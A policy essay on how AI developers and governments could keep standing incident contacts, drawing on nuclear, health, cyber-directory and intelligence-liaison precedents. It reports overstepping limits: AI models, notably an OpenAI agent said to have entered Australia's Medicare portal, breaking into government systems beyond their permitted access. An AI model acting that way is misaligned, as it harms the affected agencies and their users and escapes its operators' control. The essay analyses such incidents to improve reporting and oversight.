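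UNIDIR (2023) had studied existing directories beforehand and recommended that whoever ran the new one regularly ask states for updates and send test messages. The UN's disarmament office now tests the directory every six months, without announcing the exact time. In the second test, on 10 December 2024, the office emailed 281 contacts in 112 states and asked for a reply within 48 hours, according to its briefing transcribed in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

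| Result of the December 2024 test | Number |
|---|---|
| Contacts that replied within 48 hours | 179 |
| Contacts that replied late | 22 |
| Contacts that did not reply | 67 |
| States where every contact replied | 46 |
| States where some contacts replied | 46 |
| States where no contact replied | 20 |

The first three numbers do not account for 13 of the contacts. The directory reached 64% of its contacts on time, and in 18% of the states nobody answered at all. The UN official apologised that the test fell close to Christmas, but incidents can also happen at that time of year.

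These figures give a rough idea of how much a second contact adds. If each contact misses a message with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a state with $n$ contacts is silent with probability

$P = q^n$

The states had two or three contacts each on average. If contacts failed to reply independently of one another, about four to ten of the 112 states should have been silent. The lower figure takes $q$ as 0.24, counting only contacts that never replied, and the higher takes it as 0.36, counting everyone who missed the deadline. The actual number of silent states was twice the higher figure. Some states may have named only one person, which would explain part of the gap. The rest probably arose because contacts in the same country shared a fault, such as an outdated list or a spam filter. The UN official asked delegates to save the sender's address so that the test would not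 land in junk mail. A substitute contact is much more useful if the message reaches them by a different route.

The police network did somewhat better. About 90% of its countries answered within a day, while 82% of countries in the UN test had at least one contact who replied at all. The comparison is loose because the tests had different rules and members, but one plausible reason for any gap is practice. Investigators use the police contacts in ordinary casework, as the Council of Europe points out, while a diplomat may hear from the UN directory only when somebody tests it. An AI incident contact would be closer to the UN directory, because a serious incident in any one country should be rare. The developer and the regulator could keep the contact in practice by, for example, exchanging news about software weaknesses once a month.

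More than 120 countries had nominated contacts for the UN directory by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). In March 2025, contacts from member states practised exchanging information about a fictional incident in three-hour online sessions. It is not publicly known whether any government has used the directory in a real incident. Argentina's delegate told a UN session in July 2026 that test messages would not be enough and that states also had to trust the directory enough to use it (United Nations, transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*).

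Australia told the same session that channels of communication must exist before a crisis. An OpenAI model had already entered the Medicare portal by then, and nobody in the Australian government would learn of it for about seven more weeks. The UN directory could not have helped, because its contacts represent governments. Some states had proposed separate contact points for the private sector, but others were cautious, including China and the United States, according to Dominioni. The strongest AI developers are based in those two countries. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) points out that companies share intelligence on attacks as soon as they detect them, often before governments grasp the scale. Yet member states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to join the process this year, and Russia alone objected to 43.

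### The EU's CSIRTs Network

The EU's CSIRTs Network links the member states' national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) and the team that protects the EU's own institutions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, serves as its secretariat. Under the NIS2 directive, a national authority that learns of a significant incident affecting other member states must inform them and ENISA without undue delay. Each CSIRT must also have several means of contact and avoid any single point of failure.

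If an AI model broke into hospitals in Austria and Portugal and only the Austrian one noticed, the Austrian authorities would have to tell the Portuguese. They would do this based on the Austrian hospital's report, even if the model's developer had said nothing.

ENISA runs exercises for the network, and its teams worked together during the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017. Its record is still hard to judge from outside, because there seem to be no published response times to compare with those of the UN or the police network.

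### Who holds the facts

In nuclear and health emergencies, the government that must give the warning controls the place where the emergency began, and can send inspectors into the power station or epidemiologists into the hospital. When an AI model breaks into a foreign server, however, neither the government of the country where the server is located nor the developer's own government has the logs.

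| | Nuclear accident | Disease outbreak | Break-in by an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | The plant's operator | Doctors and laboratories | The developer, if it checks its logs |
| Can other countries notice? | Yes, with radiation monitors | Sometimes, through sick travellers or news reports | Only if the victim recognises the traffic |
| Who must warn them? | The government of the country where it happened | The government of the country where it happened | No government, and the developer only under some laws |
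| Who can compel the source to talk? | The same government | The same government | Mostly the developer's home government |

The contrast is less sharp for nuclear power than the table suggests, because private companies run many reactors. An American plant's operator must tell the US nuclear regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. The regulator also has its own inspectors stationed at the site, so the government can warn other countries with facts it has partly checked. A treaty between governments can therefore work even when a company holds the facts, provided the home government has a quick, compulsory way to get them. The United States has no equivalent federal system for AI.

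If Washington did create such a rule, the next step would be to require the home government to warn any country affected by one of its companies' models, wherever the servers were. The Convention's wording on "legal entities" under a state's control would be a good model for this. The requirement would suit host countries that the developer has never dealt with, but it would bring back the problems of going through the home government.

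The more serious difference is that radiation is easier to detect than an intrusion by a model. Sweden found out about Chernobyl because radiation set off an alarm, and scientists could work out from the wind roughly where the cloud had come from. An intrusion by a model leaves traces too, but Services Australia had them for twelve weeks without noticing. A government that relies only on being told cannot catch a company that says nothing. In the ruthenium case, the source also said nothing, but it could not hide the cloud.

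Incentives to share warnings also differ. Any country can have an outbreak, so every government has some reason to want prompt warnings and to give them. The strongest AI developers are in only two countries, so most others would only receive warnings. That imbalance need not prevent an agreement, since many countries without reactors joined the nuclear convention. But countries with reactors also have neighbours with reactors, so they have something to gain from the rule. The American government would gain less from a duty to warn a country like Slovenia about AI, because Slovenia would have few warnings to give in return.

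A national focal point that notifies WHO speaks for its own state, whereas an OpenAI duty officer who calls the Australian government has to consider US export rules and courts.

### Features an AI contact can copy

In these systems the contact is an office, and AI developers could adopt that arrangement with little change. A government that has only one engineer's mobile number loses its contact when she resigns. Both sides could confirm their contact details every year, as focal points do with WHO, and after any reorganisation, since a young company may reorganise more than once a year.

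The UN test suggests that the substitute should work in a different office and use a different mail system from the first contact, because two people who share both can miss the same message. At a developer, the first contact could be a security officer in San Francisco and the substitute a colleague in London or Singapore on a separate telephone system. The host government could pair its national CSIRT with the police operations room.

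Tests transfer too, but an email that asks only for an acknowledgement measures very little. In the terms of the delay sum, it covers delivery and reading, and leaves out the time needed to find the facts and hand them to someone with power to act. Nuclear planners deal with this by running exercises of different sizes, and a developer and a government could do the same:

- a telephone call at an unannounced hour, to see whether somebody answers;
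- a question that the person on duty can answer only by reaching the security team, such as whether a given internet address belongs to the company;
- a half-day exercise once a year, with a fictional break-in that runs from the first call to a minister's briefing.

The workload is small. If a developer had contacts in 30 countries and took four calls a year from each country, it would answer 120 calls a year, or a little over two a week. The smaller tests would also show who needs clearance before speaking, a common obstacle for the health focal points that a friendly test message does not reveal.

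A duty to answer questions may be the most useful feature to take from these systems. Under the nuclear convention, an affected state can ask for more information after receiving a notice. Under the health rules, WHO can ask before anyone has sent one. A host government could have a similar right to describe what it had seen, with times and internet addresses, and ask whether one of the developer's models was responsible. The developer would have to send a first reply within 24 hours, even if only to say that it was investigating.

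Such a right needs a filter, because a government would often have to ask every developer. If the Australian Signals Directorate asked six developers about each of the 1,200 or so cyber incidents it handles in a year, each would get more than three questions a day from Australia alone. The two sides could limit questions to cases with some sign of an AI agent, such as traffic from addresses that the developer uses. This limit would be hard to apply, since developers rent computers from the same cloud companies as everybody else. The right would work much better if developers published the addresses that their agents use.

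WHO's authority to follow up unofficial reports would be harder to copy for AI, because it depends on a body that most governments accept as neutral. Until AI has such a body, each host government has to ask about these reports itself. Like WHO, it could withhold its source's name when it asks, so that an engineer or outside researcher who noticed something could come forward.

More channels also mean more work for the people who answer them. Vanuatu's delegate told the UN session in July 2026 that the same few officials have to run every channel a small state belongs to, and listed four kinds that already exist. Australia's Permanent Mission has also stressed in UN statements that the directory needs upkeep and regular tests to stay useful. A separate AI directory would give those officials one more list to maintain and one more test to answer, which is another reason for a small state to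 use a desk it already staffs.

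## What intelligence liaison can and cannot teach

The nuclear, health and cyber alert networks mostly connect officials who have never met. Intelligence services, by contrast, send officers abroad to get to know the people they may one day have to warn, a practice called liaison. Liaison is a tempting model for a standing incident contact because the officers are in place before a crisis and are used to passing on sensitive news that may turn out to be wrong.

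### How intelligence services share information

*Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable* (Born, Leigh and Wills, 2015), a guide for the bodies that oversee intelligence services, describes the usual arrangement. A service posts an officer to a partner's capital, occasionally inside the partner's own headquarters. The officer meets a counterpart, passes on information and sends a report home. Services normally share information in the capital of the country it concerns, so if country A learns about a terrorist group in country B, A's officer in B's capital tells B's service. Secure electronic links carry a growing share of the information, but services still prefer to deal with people they know.

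A posted liaison officer's usefulness depends on the answers that headquarters sends. The Intercept's *A&P Taking More Coordinated Approach Toward Foreign Affairs* (2018) reproduces an internal report on a 2006 meeting of liaison officers from the US National Security Agency. The officers typically had no access to the agency's internal network, and they asked for timely, "fully informed" answers to their partners' questions. An incident contact in an AI company's local office would have the same problem without access to the security team's records.

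Intelligence services expect something in return for what they share. *Foreign Intelligence Liaison* (Sims 2006) describes some liaison as a form of intelligence collection "based on barter". A large service may give a small one equipment and training, and the small one may supply information or watch a suspect in return. Born and colleagues cite an estimate that foreign partners supplied as much as 60% of the CIA's intelligence during the Cold War.

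Most intelligence exchanges follow the third-party rule, under which the recipient may not pass information on, or use it for a new purpose, without the originator's consent. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study of the law in EU countries, calls this the dominant principle of international cooperation. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* found a version in a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain. The rule depends on goodwill, because an originator rarely learns what happened to its information and can do little after a breach except share less next time. Washington Monthly (2025) reports that in 2017 the Trump administration disclosed highly classified Israeli intelligence to Russian officials in the Oval Office.

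Services also vet each other. The Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service assesses a partner's country for democratic control and respect for human rights, and checks whether the partner can arrest people. It then weighs each case against that assessment. Born and colleagues suggest that a separate unit could make the general assessment, because officers have a vested interest in their own operations.

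Intelligence services tend to share more freely with one partner than in a large group, and Born and colleagues note that they share more sensitive material when fewer states are involved. Some agreements nonetheless extend sharing to more states. In 2003, the Canadian analyst Stéphane Lefebvre told a conference that the EU and NATO had just agreed to exchange intelligence, according to Université Laval's *À l'ère de l'information stratégique*.

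Partners can still cheat. Walsh explains in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that a sender can invent or withhold intelligence or exaggerate its quality, and a recipient can pass it to others. Cheating is hard to detect because both sides keep their sources secret. It is also hard to punish by damaging the cheater's reputation, since an accuser would have to reveal what the two had shared.

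Walsh lists five remedies. Partners can share only where their interests match, specify exactly what they will share, monitor each other, attach punishments to cheating, or reshape the partner's service. The last three usually require one state to dominate. In the early Cold War, the United States took a direct part in managing West German intelligence, and West Germany accepted this because it also benefited. Bock, in *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, tested dominance as an explanation in two relationships and found little support for it in either.

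### The best case for copying liaison

The strongest argument for building trust early comes from a warning that Canada received but did not trust. In June 1985 a bomb planted by a Sikh militant group with members in Canada destroyed Air India Flight 182 on its way from Montreal to India, killing 329 people. Indian intelligence had told the Canadian services about the group, its members and the growing threat. Born and colleagues recount that the Canadians decided not to rely on this information because they had no long-standing relationship with Indian intelligence, thought India was exaggerating and suspected bias.

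In terms of the delay sum, the Indian warning got as far as verification and stopped there. A list of telephone numbers would not have helped, because the Canadians knew who was calling but had too little experience of the caller to judge the message. An inquiry found other failures, so trust alone might not have saved the aircraft. But a government that first hears from an AI developer during an incident would have the same difficulty judging the message, and it could make the opposite mistake of believing too much.

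Intelligence services also have established ways of sharing doubtful information with each other. They hide a source's identity but attach a short description, such as "new source on trial", so that the reader knows how much weight to give the report. Norwegian rules require the country's Police Security Service to tell foreign partners whenever information is unverified. A developer could do the same by marking each statement in a warning as confirmed, probable or unchecked.

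Such marks help only if they stay attached when the report is passed on. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the German foreign intelligence service sent more than 90 reports from an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, to American military intelligence, which passed them to the CIA. He later admitted that he had invented his claims about biological weapons. German officials say they warned the Americans about his reliability, and the Americans dispute how clearly. The CIA had no direct access to him and gave the reports great weight anyway. A minister who reads a third-hand summary of a developer's first telephone call could also give unconfirmed claims too much weight.

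Sims distinguishes between sharing a secret assessment and sharing the secret source behind it, a distinction that suits AI companies well. A developer can tell a hospital that a model probably entered its network on Tuesday, and through which weakness, without sharing the model or the prompts that led it there. Named contacts, trust built beforehand, protected sources and honest labels are worth copying, and none of them requires the rest of the intelligence relationship.

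### Where the comparison breaks down

| Feature | Two intelligence services | An AI developer and a host government |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Either can stop sharing | The government can fine the company or ban its product |
| Exchange | Each has secrets or favours to offer | Most of the information comes from the company |
| Cause of the problem | Usually a common adversary | Possibly the company's own model |
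| Publicity | Secret | The government owes the public reasons |
| Onward sharing | With the originator's consent | Other victims need a warning |
| Frequency | Up to daily | Perhaps once in several years |

Intelligence partners are more unequal than the table implies, since a small service often depends on a large one. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* mentions American liaison with adversaries on particular issues, and with non-state groups such as Kurdish organisations. Unlike a regulator, an intelligence service cannot fine its partner. A developer's lawyer reads every message to a regulator as possible evidence, a precaution a liaison officer seldom needs.

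The company can also be the stronger partner. A small state has no technical staff to check a developer's account and may badly want the company to open an office or a data centre. In Walsh's terms, the state would be the subordinate partner, but without the aid or protection that such partners normally get. His first two remedies would still work, because the two sides can agree in writing which incidents the company will report and what each report will contain.

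Reciprocity is harder to reproduce. A government can properly warn a company that a foreign service is trying to steal its model, share the results of the government's own tests, or help the company reach a victim. It should not offer a smaller fine or a contract in exchange for information. Sims considers liaison that involves political or military deals especially difficult to manage. A regulator who traded leniency for information would have the same difficulty, and less right to make the deal.

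A country that shares intelligence as a favour can also threaten to stop. The United States once cut off intelligence cooperation with New Zealand to punish it for banning ships with nuclear weapons from its harbours. If reporting were voluntary, an AI developer could similarly stop reporting incidents to a country that had fined it. A legal duty to report removes that threat.

The comparison works best when there is an outside adversary. If criminals steal a model's weights or use a chatbot to plan an attack, the company and the government want the same people caught, much as two intelligence services do. In the Medicare breach, however, the intruder was OpenAI's own model, so the government needed the company's help and also had to ask whether the company had broken the law. One contact can take both kinds of call, but the official who answers should not promise the same relationship in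 both.

Frequency matters because trust in liaison depends on future dealings. Suppose that a partner who gets caught cheating loses the relationship. Let $f$ be the number of exchanges a year, $V$ the value of each to that partner, $d$ the chance of getting caught and $r$ the yearly rate at which the partner discounts the future. Honesty then pays as long as the gain from cheating, $G$, satisfies

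$G < \frac{d f V}{r}$

If cheating has a 20% chance of detection and the discount rate is 10%, cheating is worthwhile for two intelligence services that trade information 250 times a year only if it brings in more than the benefit of 500 exchanges. For a company and a government with one incident every two years, the threshold is a single exchange. The numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that better estimates would hardly close it. Routine monthly contact would raise the threshold to 24 exchanges, though a routine call is worth less than a real warning. Governments therefore cannot rely on goodwill as intelligence services do, and need penalties for concealment and their own ways to discover incidents.

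### Secrecy and the third-party rule

Intelligence services can keep even the existence of a partnership secret. A regulator that orders a company to change or withdraw a product has to give reasons, which the company can challenge in court and the public can judge. It cannot do this if its reasons depend on information that nobody may reveal. Ahmed Zaoui, a former Algerian member of parliament, claimed asylum in New Zealand in December 2002. The authorities refused his claim and held him for almost two years on the basis of a security certificate. The country's intelligence service had relied on reports from foreign services and argued that disclosing much of the material would harm its relations with them. It later withdrew the certificate.

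An AI incident contact can keep some information confidential for a while without being secret itself. The government can publish the agreement, the number of reports it receives and how long it takes to act on them. It can hold back the details of a weakness until the owner has repaired it.

The third-party rule would do the most damage if governments copied it unchanged. If a model broke into an Australian health agency through a flaw in common software, and a hospital in New Zealand ran the same software, the strict rule would stop Canberra from warning Wellington until the developer agreed. The developer might take a day to consult its lawyers, or refuse because a wider warning would attract journalists. The Traffic Light Protocol has a similar weakness, since the sender chooses the colour that determines how widely the information can be shared.

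Intelligence services partly solve the problem of sharing sensitive reports by writing some of them in two parts, with a lower section that leaves out the source and may circulate more widely. A developer's warning could use the same layout. The upper part would contain the company's logs and stay with the recipient. The lower part would describe the flaw and the traces to look for, and any government could forward it to possible victims at once. The agreement would have to permit this forwarding in advance.

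A time limit also helps. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established American team that handles software flaws, normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it first contacts the software's maker, whether or not a repair exists. The maker can argue for a different date but cannot block publication indefinitely. Forty-five days is far too long to wait before warning other victims of an active intrusion, but it would be a reasonable limit on withholding information from the public.

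The rule can also keep information from the people who are supposed to check the government. *International Intelligence Cooperation and Accountability*, an earlier collection that Born, Leigh and Wills edited, calls it perhaps the most "jealously protected" national security privilege. If an oversight committee counts as a third party, a foreign service can in effect veto the committee's inquiry. Canadian, Dutch and Norwegian overseers have refused to be treated as third parties, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has backed their view.

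The Australian public knows how long the Medicare warning sat in a mailbox because a senator asked for the emails and a minister tabled them. If OpenAI had been able to veto their release, the public might never have learned about the nine days the warning spent inside the government, which were more the government's failure than OpenAI's. Born and colleagues recommend that intelligence services consider adding a clause to their agreements that allows a named oversight body to examine the cooperation. A developer's agreement with a host government should include a similar clause.

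### Maher Arar

Dropping every limit on shared information is also dangerous, especially when the information is about a person. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police first noticed Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, in October 2001, when he met a man they were investigating for links to al-Qaeda. They wanted to interview Arar as a witness and never considered him a suspect.

According to the Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006), Canadian police asked American customs to watch for Arar and his wife and, without any basis, described the couple as "Islamic Extremist individuals" suspected of links to al-Qaeda. They also gave American agencies the investigation's entire database without screening it for relevance and accuracy, which their own policy required. They attached no caveats, which are written conditions on how a recipient may use information.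 In September 2002 American officials arrested Arar while he was changing planes in New York, held him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him and kept him for nearly a year.

The commission, led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in the decision to send Arar to Syria. It thought the Americans had very likely relied on information from the Canadian police, but it had to infer this because American officials declined to testify. The commission found that leaving out a caveat raised the risk to Arar, but did not claim that including one would have saved him.

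After the attacks of September 2001, Canadian and American agencies agreed to share information faster. Senior Canadian officers meant to keep the usual safeguards, but their instructions went down the chain of command by word of mouth, and the investigators came to believe that "caveats were down".

False suspicion also came back to Canada as apparent new evidence. The foreign ministry gave the police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service a summary of a statement Arar had made in Syrian custody, without telling them that it was probably the product of torture. Some officials then suspected him more. The damage was hard to undo because the United States refused repeated Canadian requests to take him off its terrorist watch list, according to the Canadian research institute IRPP.

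An AI company could start a similar chain. Its reviewers might refer a user to the police in one country as "possibly planning violence", and those police might tell a second country that the user is a violent extremist, when the user may have been writing a novel. Companies have less investigative experience than the Canadian police did and usually know the user only from their chats, so they should describe what the person wrote and avoid labels.

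The commission's remedies transfer easily. The House of Commons of Canada's *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry* recommends that a caveat state who may use the information, what restrictions apply and whom to ask for a change. It also recommends that an independent body review how the police share information. The commission strongly supported sharing itself, and the Air India bombing is a good reason to agree.

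The two cases suggest different rules for facts about software flaws and facts about users. Facts about a flaw should go quickly to anyone who may be exposed. Facts about a user should go only to the authority that needs them, under written conditions. The developer should first vet that authority roughly as the Dutch service does, because a police force that jails the government's critics may use a person's private chats for its own purposes. Almost any government can safely receive a warning that a model is inside one of its hospitals.

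### When a contact becomes too friendly

Close private contact can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. This rarely involves bribery. Officials who depend on a company for information begin to see problems as the company does, and fining it starts to feel like betraying colleagues. Intelligence officers are prone to something similar. Born and colleagues describe professionals who resist foreign policy changes that threaten old friendships with partner services.

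In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, the American aviation regulator, that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the report under a programme that spares airlines a penalty if they disclose a violation and have already stopped it. Southwest had not stopped, and flew the same aircraft on 1,451 more flights over the next nine days. It later found cracks in six of the aircraft. The Southwest manager who handled such reports was a former FAA inspector and was close to the supervisor. The public learned of the case because two FAA inspectors complained and Congress held a hearing in 2008.

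Written records are the easiest safeguard to adopt. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service requires a written report after every contact with a foreign service, and *Surveillance by intelligence services* lists Croatia, Estonia, Germany and Hungary among the EU countries whose laws require services to keep track of such exchanges. An AI contact could write a note within a day of each call, giving the time, the facts and any promises. People speak less freely when they expect a journalist to read the note. The two sides can reduce that problem by agreeing when notes become public, but they should still keep notes. Without them, they could end up like the Canadian police, who had nothing in writing to settle what "sharing faster" meant.

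Rotation is a more disruptive remedy. After the Southwest case, the Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended periodically moving FAA supervisors between airlines. But liaison works because particular people know each other, and a government that replaces its contact every two years repeatedly loses those relationships. Staggered terms avoid much of the loss. If the contact and the substitute each serve three years, and one of them changes every 18 months, the company always has someone it knows. Both sides should do this, since a company's contact can also become too attached to an official. A ban on quickly changing sides would also help. In 2011 the FAA barred airlines from using a former inspector to represent them before the agency if that person had overseen them in the previous two years.

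The most direct way to fix this fault is to separate the contact from enforcement. The FAA supervisor both received Southwest's report and decided how to treat it. A government can give the first job to its CSIRT or a duty desk and the second to a regulator who is not the company's contact. A friendly desk could then withhold bad news from the regulator, so it should have to copy every report to the regulator within a fixed time and should have no say in the penalty. Companies will be less candid if they know the regulator will read everything, which is the problem that limited-use protection is meant to solve.

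None of these measures addresses the less personal form of capture, in which officials trust the company because nobody else can explain the model. Monthly calls between a developer and a government help keep both sides honest, but they would deepen that dependence. An AI safety institute that can test the model and contradict the company is probably a better protection than any rule about social contact between officials and company staff.

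### CSIRTs as a closer comparison

Computer security teams have many of the advantages of intelligence liaison and fewer of its drawbacks. They deal with companies every day, usually cannot punish them, and expect incomplete reports. Their job includes warning other possible victims, and much of what they learn ends up in public advisories.

Trust between incident response teams also depends less on friendship than trust in intelligence liaison does. A team that wants to join FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, needs existing members to sponsor it and has to show how it works. Members can then trust a team they don't know to some extent. Developers and governments could do something similar. A government that has tested a company's contact could vouch for it to other governments, so a small state would not have to start from nothing.

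The comparison also fails in other ways. A CSIRT normally hears from a victim or from a researcher who has found a flaw. It has less experience with a company that reports its own product as the intruder, and no established way to decide when to stop treating that company as a helper.

Some CSIRTs are part of intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and its Australian counterpart has a similar position. A foreign developer that reports an unrepaired flaw to either centre is informing an agency that also breaks into computers. The agreement should therefore state that the government will use the report only to protect systems, although the company would be unlikely to detect a breach of this commitment.

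The most serious gap appears after the repair. A CSIRT can close its file once the agency has fixed the server and replaced the stolen passwords, but the model that broke in may still be running and could find a different flaw in a different country next week. Someone with the power to insist on an answer has to ask the developer what it has changed. A CSIRT is well placed to take the first call, but it has to hand that question to a regulator before closing the file.

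## Agreements and proposals for setting up contacts before release

Since the start of 2026, several governments have signed safety agreements with AI developers, mainly to test models together and attract investment. Only Singapore's agreement with Anthropic appears to cover incidents, and press reports about it mention no named contact and no deadline.

### What the signed agreements contain

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed an agreement on 1 April 2026, which Australia published in full. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) sets out plans for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. It has no clause on incidents, names no contact for them and sets no deadline. It is a statement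 of intent and "not intended to have legal effect". The wording is firmer on data centres, where Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's published expectations.

Anthropic promised more in its own announcement than the text requires. It said it would share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations, as it already did with the American, British and Japanese institutes. An Australian official could learn a lot about a new model this way without being told about an incident, such as the model entering a hospital's network.

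A ministerial briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information may show why incidents did not come up. The released parts list the ministers' aims for their meeting with Amodei as encouraging investment, marking the signing and stressing the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Officials wrote that the MOU would work like a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate detailed arrangements, for instance on AI safety. An arrangement on incidents could be added this way without changes to the MOU itself, but neither side appears to have announced one.

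Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic six months later, after the Medicare breach had become public. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Chng Kai Fong, the top official at Singapore's digital ministry, signed it on 13 October 2026, the day before the company opened its Singapore office. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* lists incident response among the subjects, and The Straits Times describes that part as technical exchanges. This suggests the two sides would compare methods of handling incidents, which the Frontier Model Forum would class as information sharing. It is unclear whether Anthropic also agreed to tell Singapore about particular incidents.

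Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, separately promised at a press conference that the company would tell governments about incidents of concern "as quickly as we responsibly can", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. Anthropic decides which incidents are of concern and how fast is responsible, so it has about as much discretion as OpenAI has under its condition of being "confident". Anthropic had just taken at least eight days to tell the US State Department about the visa forms.

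Singapore also gets no priority access to unreleased models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* reports that organisations there can apply to use the latest launched models to test their own security. If an unreleased model caused an incident in Singapore, the country's AI Safety Institute would probably have to judge Anthropic's account without ever having seen the model.

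Microsoft and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed an MOU on 12 June 2026. They plan to develop ways of testing models, including in different languages, and to exchange best practices, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, which does not mention incident reporting. Microsoft is not one of the leading developers, but an incident contact at Microsoft would be useful because its cloud platform offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. If a customer noticed a model misbehaving, Microsoft's staff might hear of it before the developer did.

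Microsoft has similar agreements with the British and American institutes, and both countries have arrangements to evaluate some models before release. The staff involved presumably know whom to call about a test result. But public accounts of these arrangements cover access and technical information, not who should call whom when a model damages something. In an MOU that Australia announced on 25 May 2026, the Australian and British institutes agreed to share information about AI capabilities, risks and testing, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, less than four weeks before OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal.

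| Agreement | Does it cover incidents? | Named contact | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Australia, April 2026 | No | None | None | No |
| Microsoft and Singapore, June 2026 | Apparently not | None reported | None reported | An MOU, so normally not |
| Anthropic and Singapore, October 2026 | Incident response, as a subject for exchanges | None reported | None reported | An MOU, so normally not |
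| Testing arrangements with the US and UK institutes | Not in public accounts | None reported for incidents | None reported | Voluntary in Britain; unclear in the US |
| OpenAI and Australia, reporting protocol | Yes, as its main purpose | Unknown | Unknown | Not known to be finished |

The lack of a contact in these agreements matters more than their lack of legal force, because a company and a government can exchange duty phone numbers and place a test call without a law or a contract. Each signing was an easy opportunity to do so.

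### OpenAI's reporting protocol with Australia

The only project specifically about incident reporting involves OpenAI and the Australian government. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said they were working on recommendations for formal reporting protocols, a step before drafting the protocols themselves. Neither side appears to have published any recommendations since. They may have reached a private agreement, or the government may have decided to wait for the law it announced on 10 November.

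The announcement left the future reporting duty vague. Companies would have to report "immediately", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, while Information Age reported that the regulator's penalties would apply to those that fail to notify the government "rapidly". Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the June break-in would have breached the proposed laws, according to Bot Mutiny. Until a law passes, Australia will depend on OpenAI's promise of immediate notice.

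A short protocol could cover that gap, but the Medicare case shows that it would first have to settle whom to contact. Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee that, in retrospect, OpenAI should have gone directly to government officials. Staff had seen a technical problem and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties", as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. That was reasonable, since a minister could not fix the problem, but it led them to the public mailbox. A protocol could name the agency's operations centre as the contact for the facts and the National Cyber Security Coordinator as the contact for the rest of government, and require OpenAI to call both on the same day.

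The protocol should also settle who decides whether the public hears about an incident. OpenAI lets organisations affected by incidents in its old records choose whether it names them, and otherwise publishes only a general account. This is considerate towards a private company that has not yet fixed a weakness, but a government agency could use the same choice to hide its own slow response. The protocol could therefore require both sides to name the agency once it has fixed the weakness.

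The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has said the government is open to arrangements like Anthropic's with other leading AI companies. If OpenAI signs one, the protocol could be an annex to it.

### Filing response plans in advance

Researchers have proposed more ambitious arrangements than any government has signed. The starting point was a 2024 framework by Kolt and colleagues that would give governments information well before an incident. Developers would describe their current and upcoming training runs and the fields in which they expect people to use a model. They would also report incidents, including near misses, to governments, other developers and independent experts.

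To encourage companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer receive safety information from the others only if it contributes its own. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to share with each other, but not to contact a host government, which usually has few safety findings to offer in return. The paper names only American and British government bodies, so other countries would have to work out their own place in the framework.

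Leading AI developers publish safety policies in which they commit to extra safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies are based on the assumption that prevention will work, and that they have internal triggers but no shared plan for a crisis. If prevention failed, companies, cloud providers and governments would be discussing their responses with each other for the first time, or without knowing how the others reach decisions.

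The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

1. An independent panel writes a library of scenarios, such as an attack on computer networks that also disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan for a scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
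3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios need rewriting.

The registry would mostly shorten the time needed to decide to report, which took 29 days in the Medicare case. If the library had included a developer's agent entering a foreign government's server, an honest plan from OpenAI might have read "investigate fully, then write to the agency's technical staff", while Australia might have filed a plan expecting the Prime Minister's office to hear within a day. Comparing the two would have revealed the mismatch months before June. If Services Australia had also filed a plan, it would have had to name the office that receives such a warning.

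Mengesha argues that companies would resist because the benefits of being ready are spread across society, while the developer pays for the staff and accepts limits on its freedom to act. A vague policy also helps a company bargain with regulators. To overcome this resistance, the authority could reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. A published reward open to every company carries less risk of capture than a private favour.

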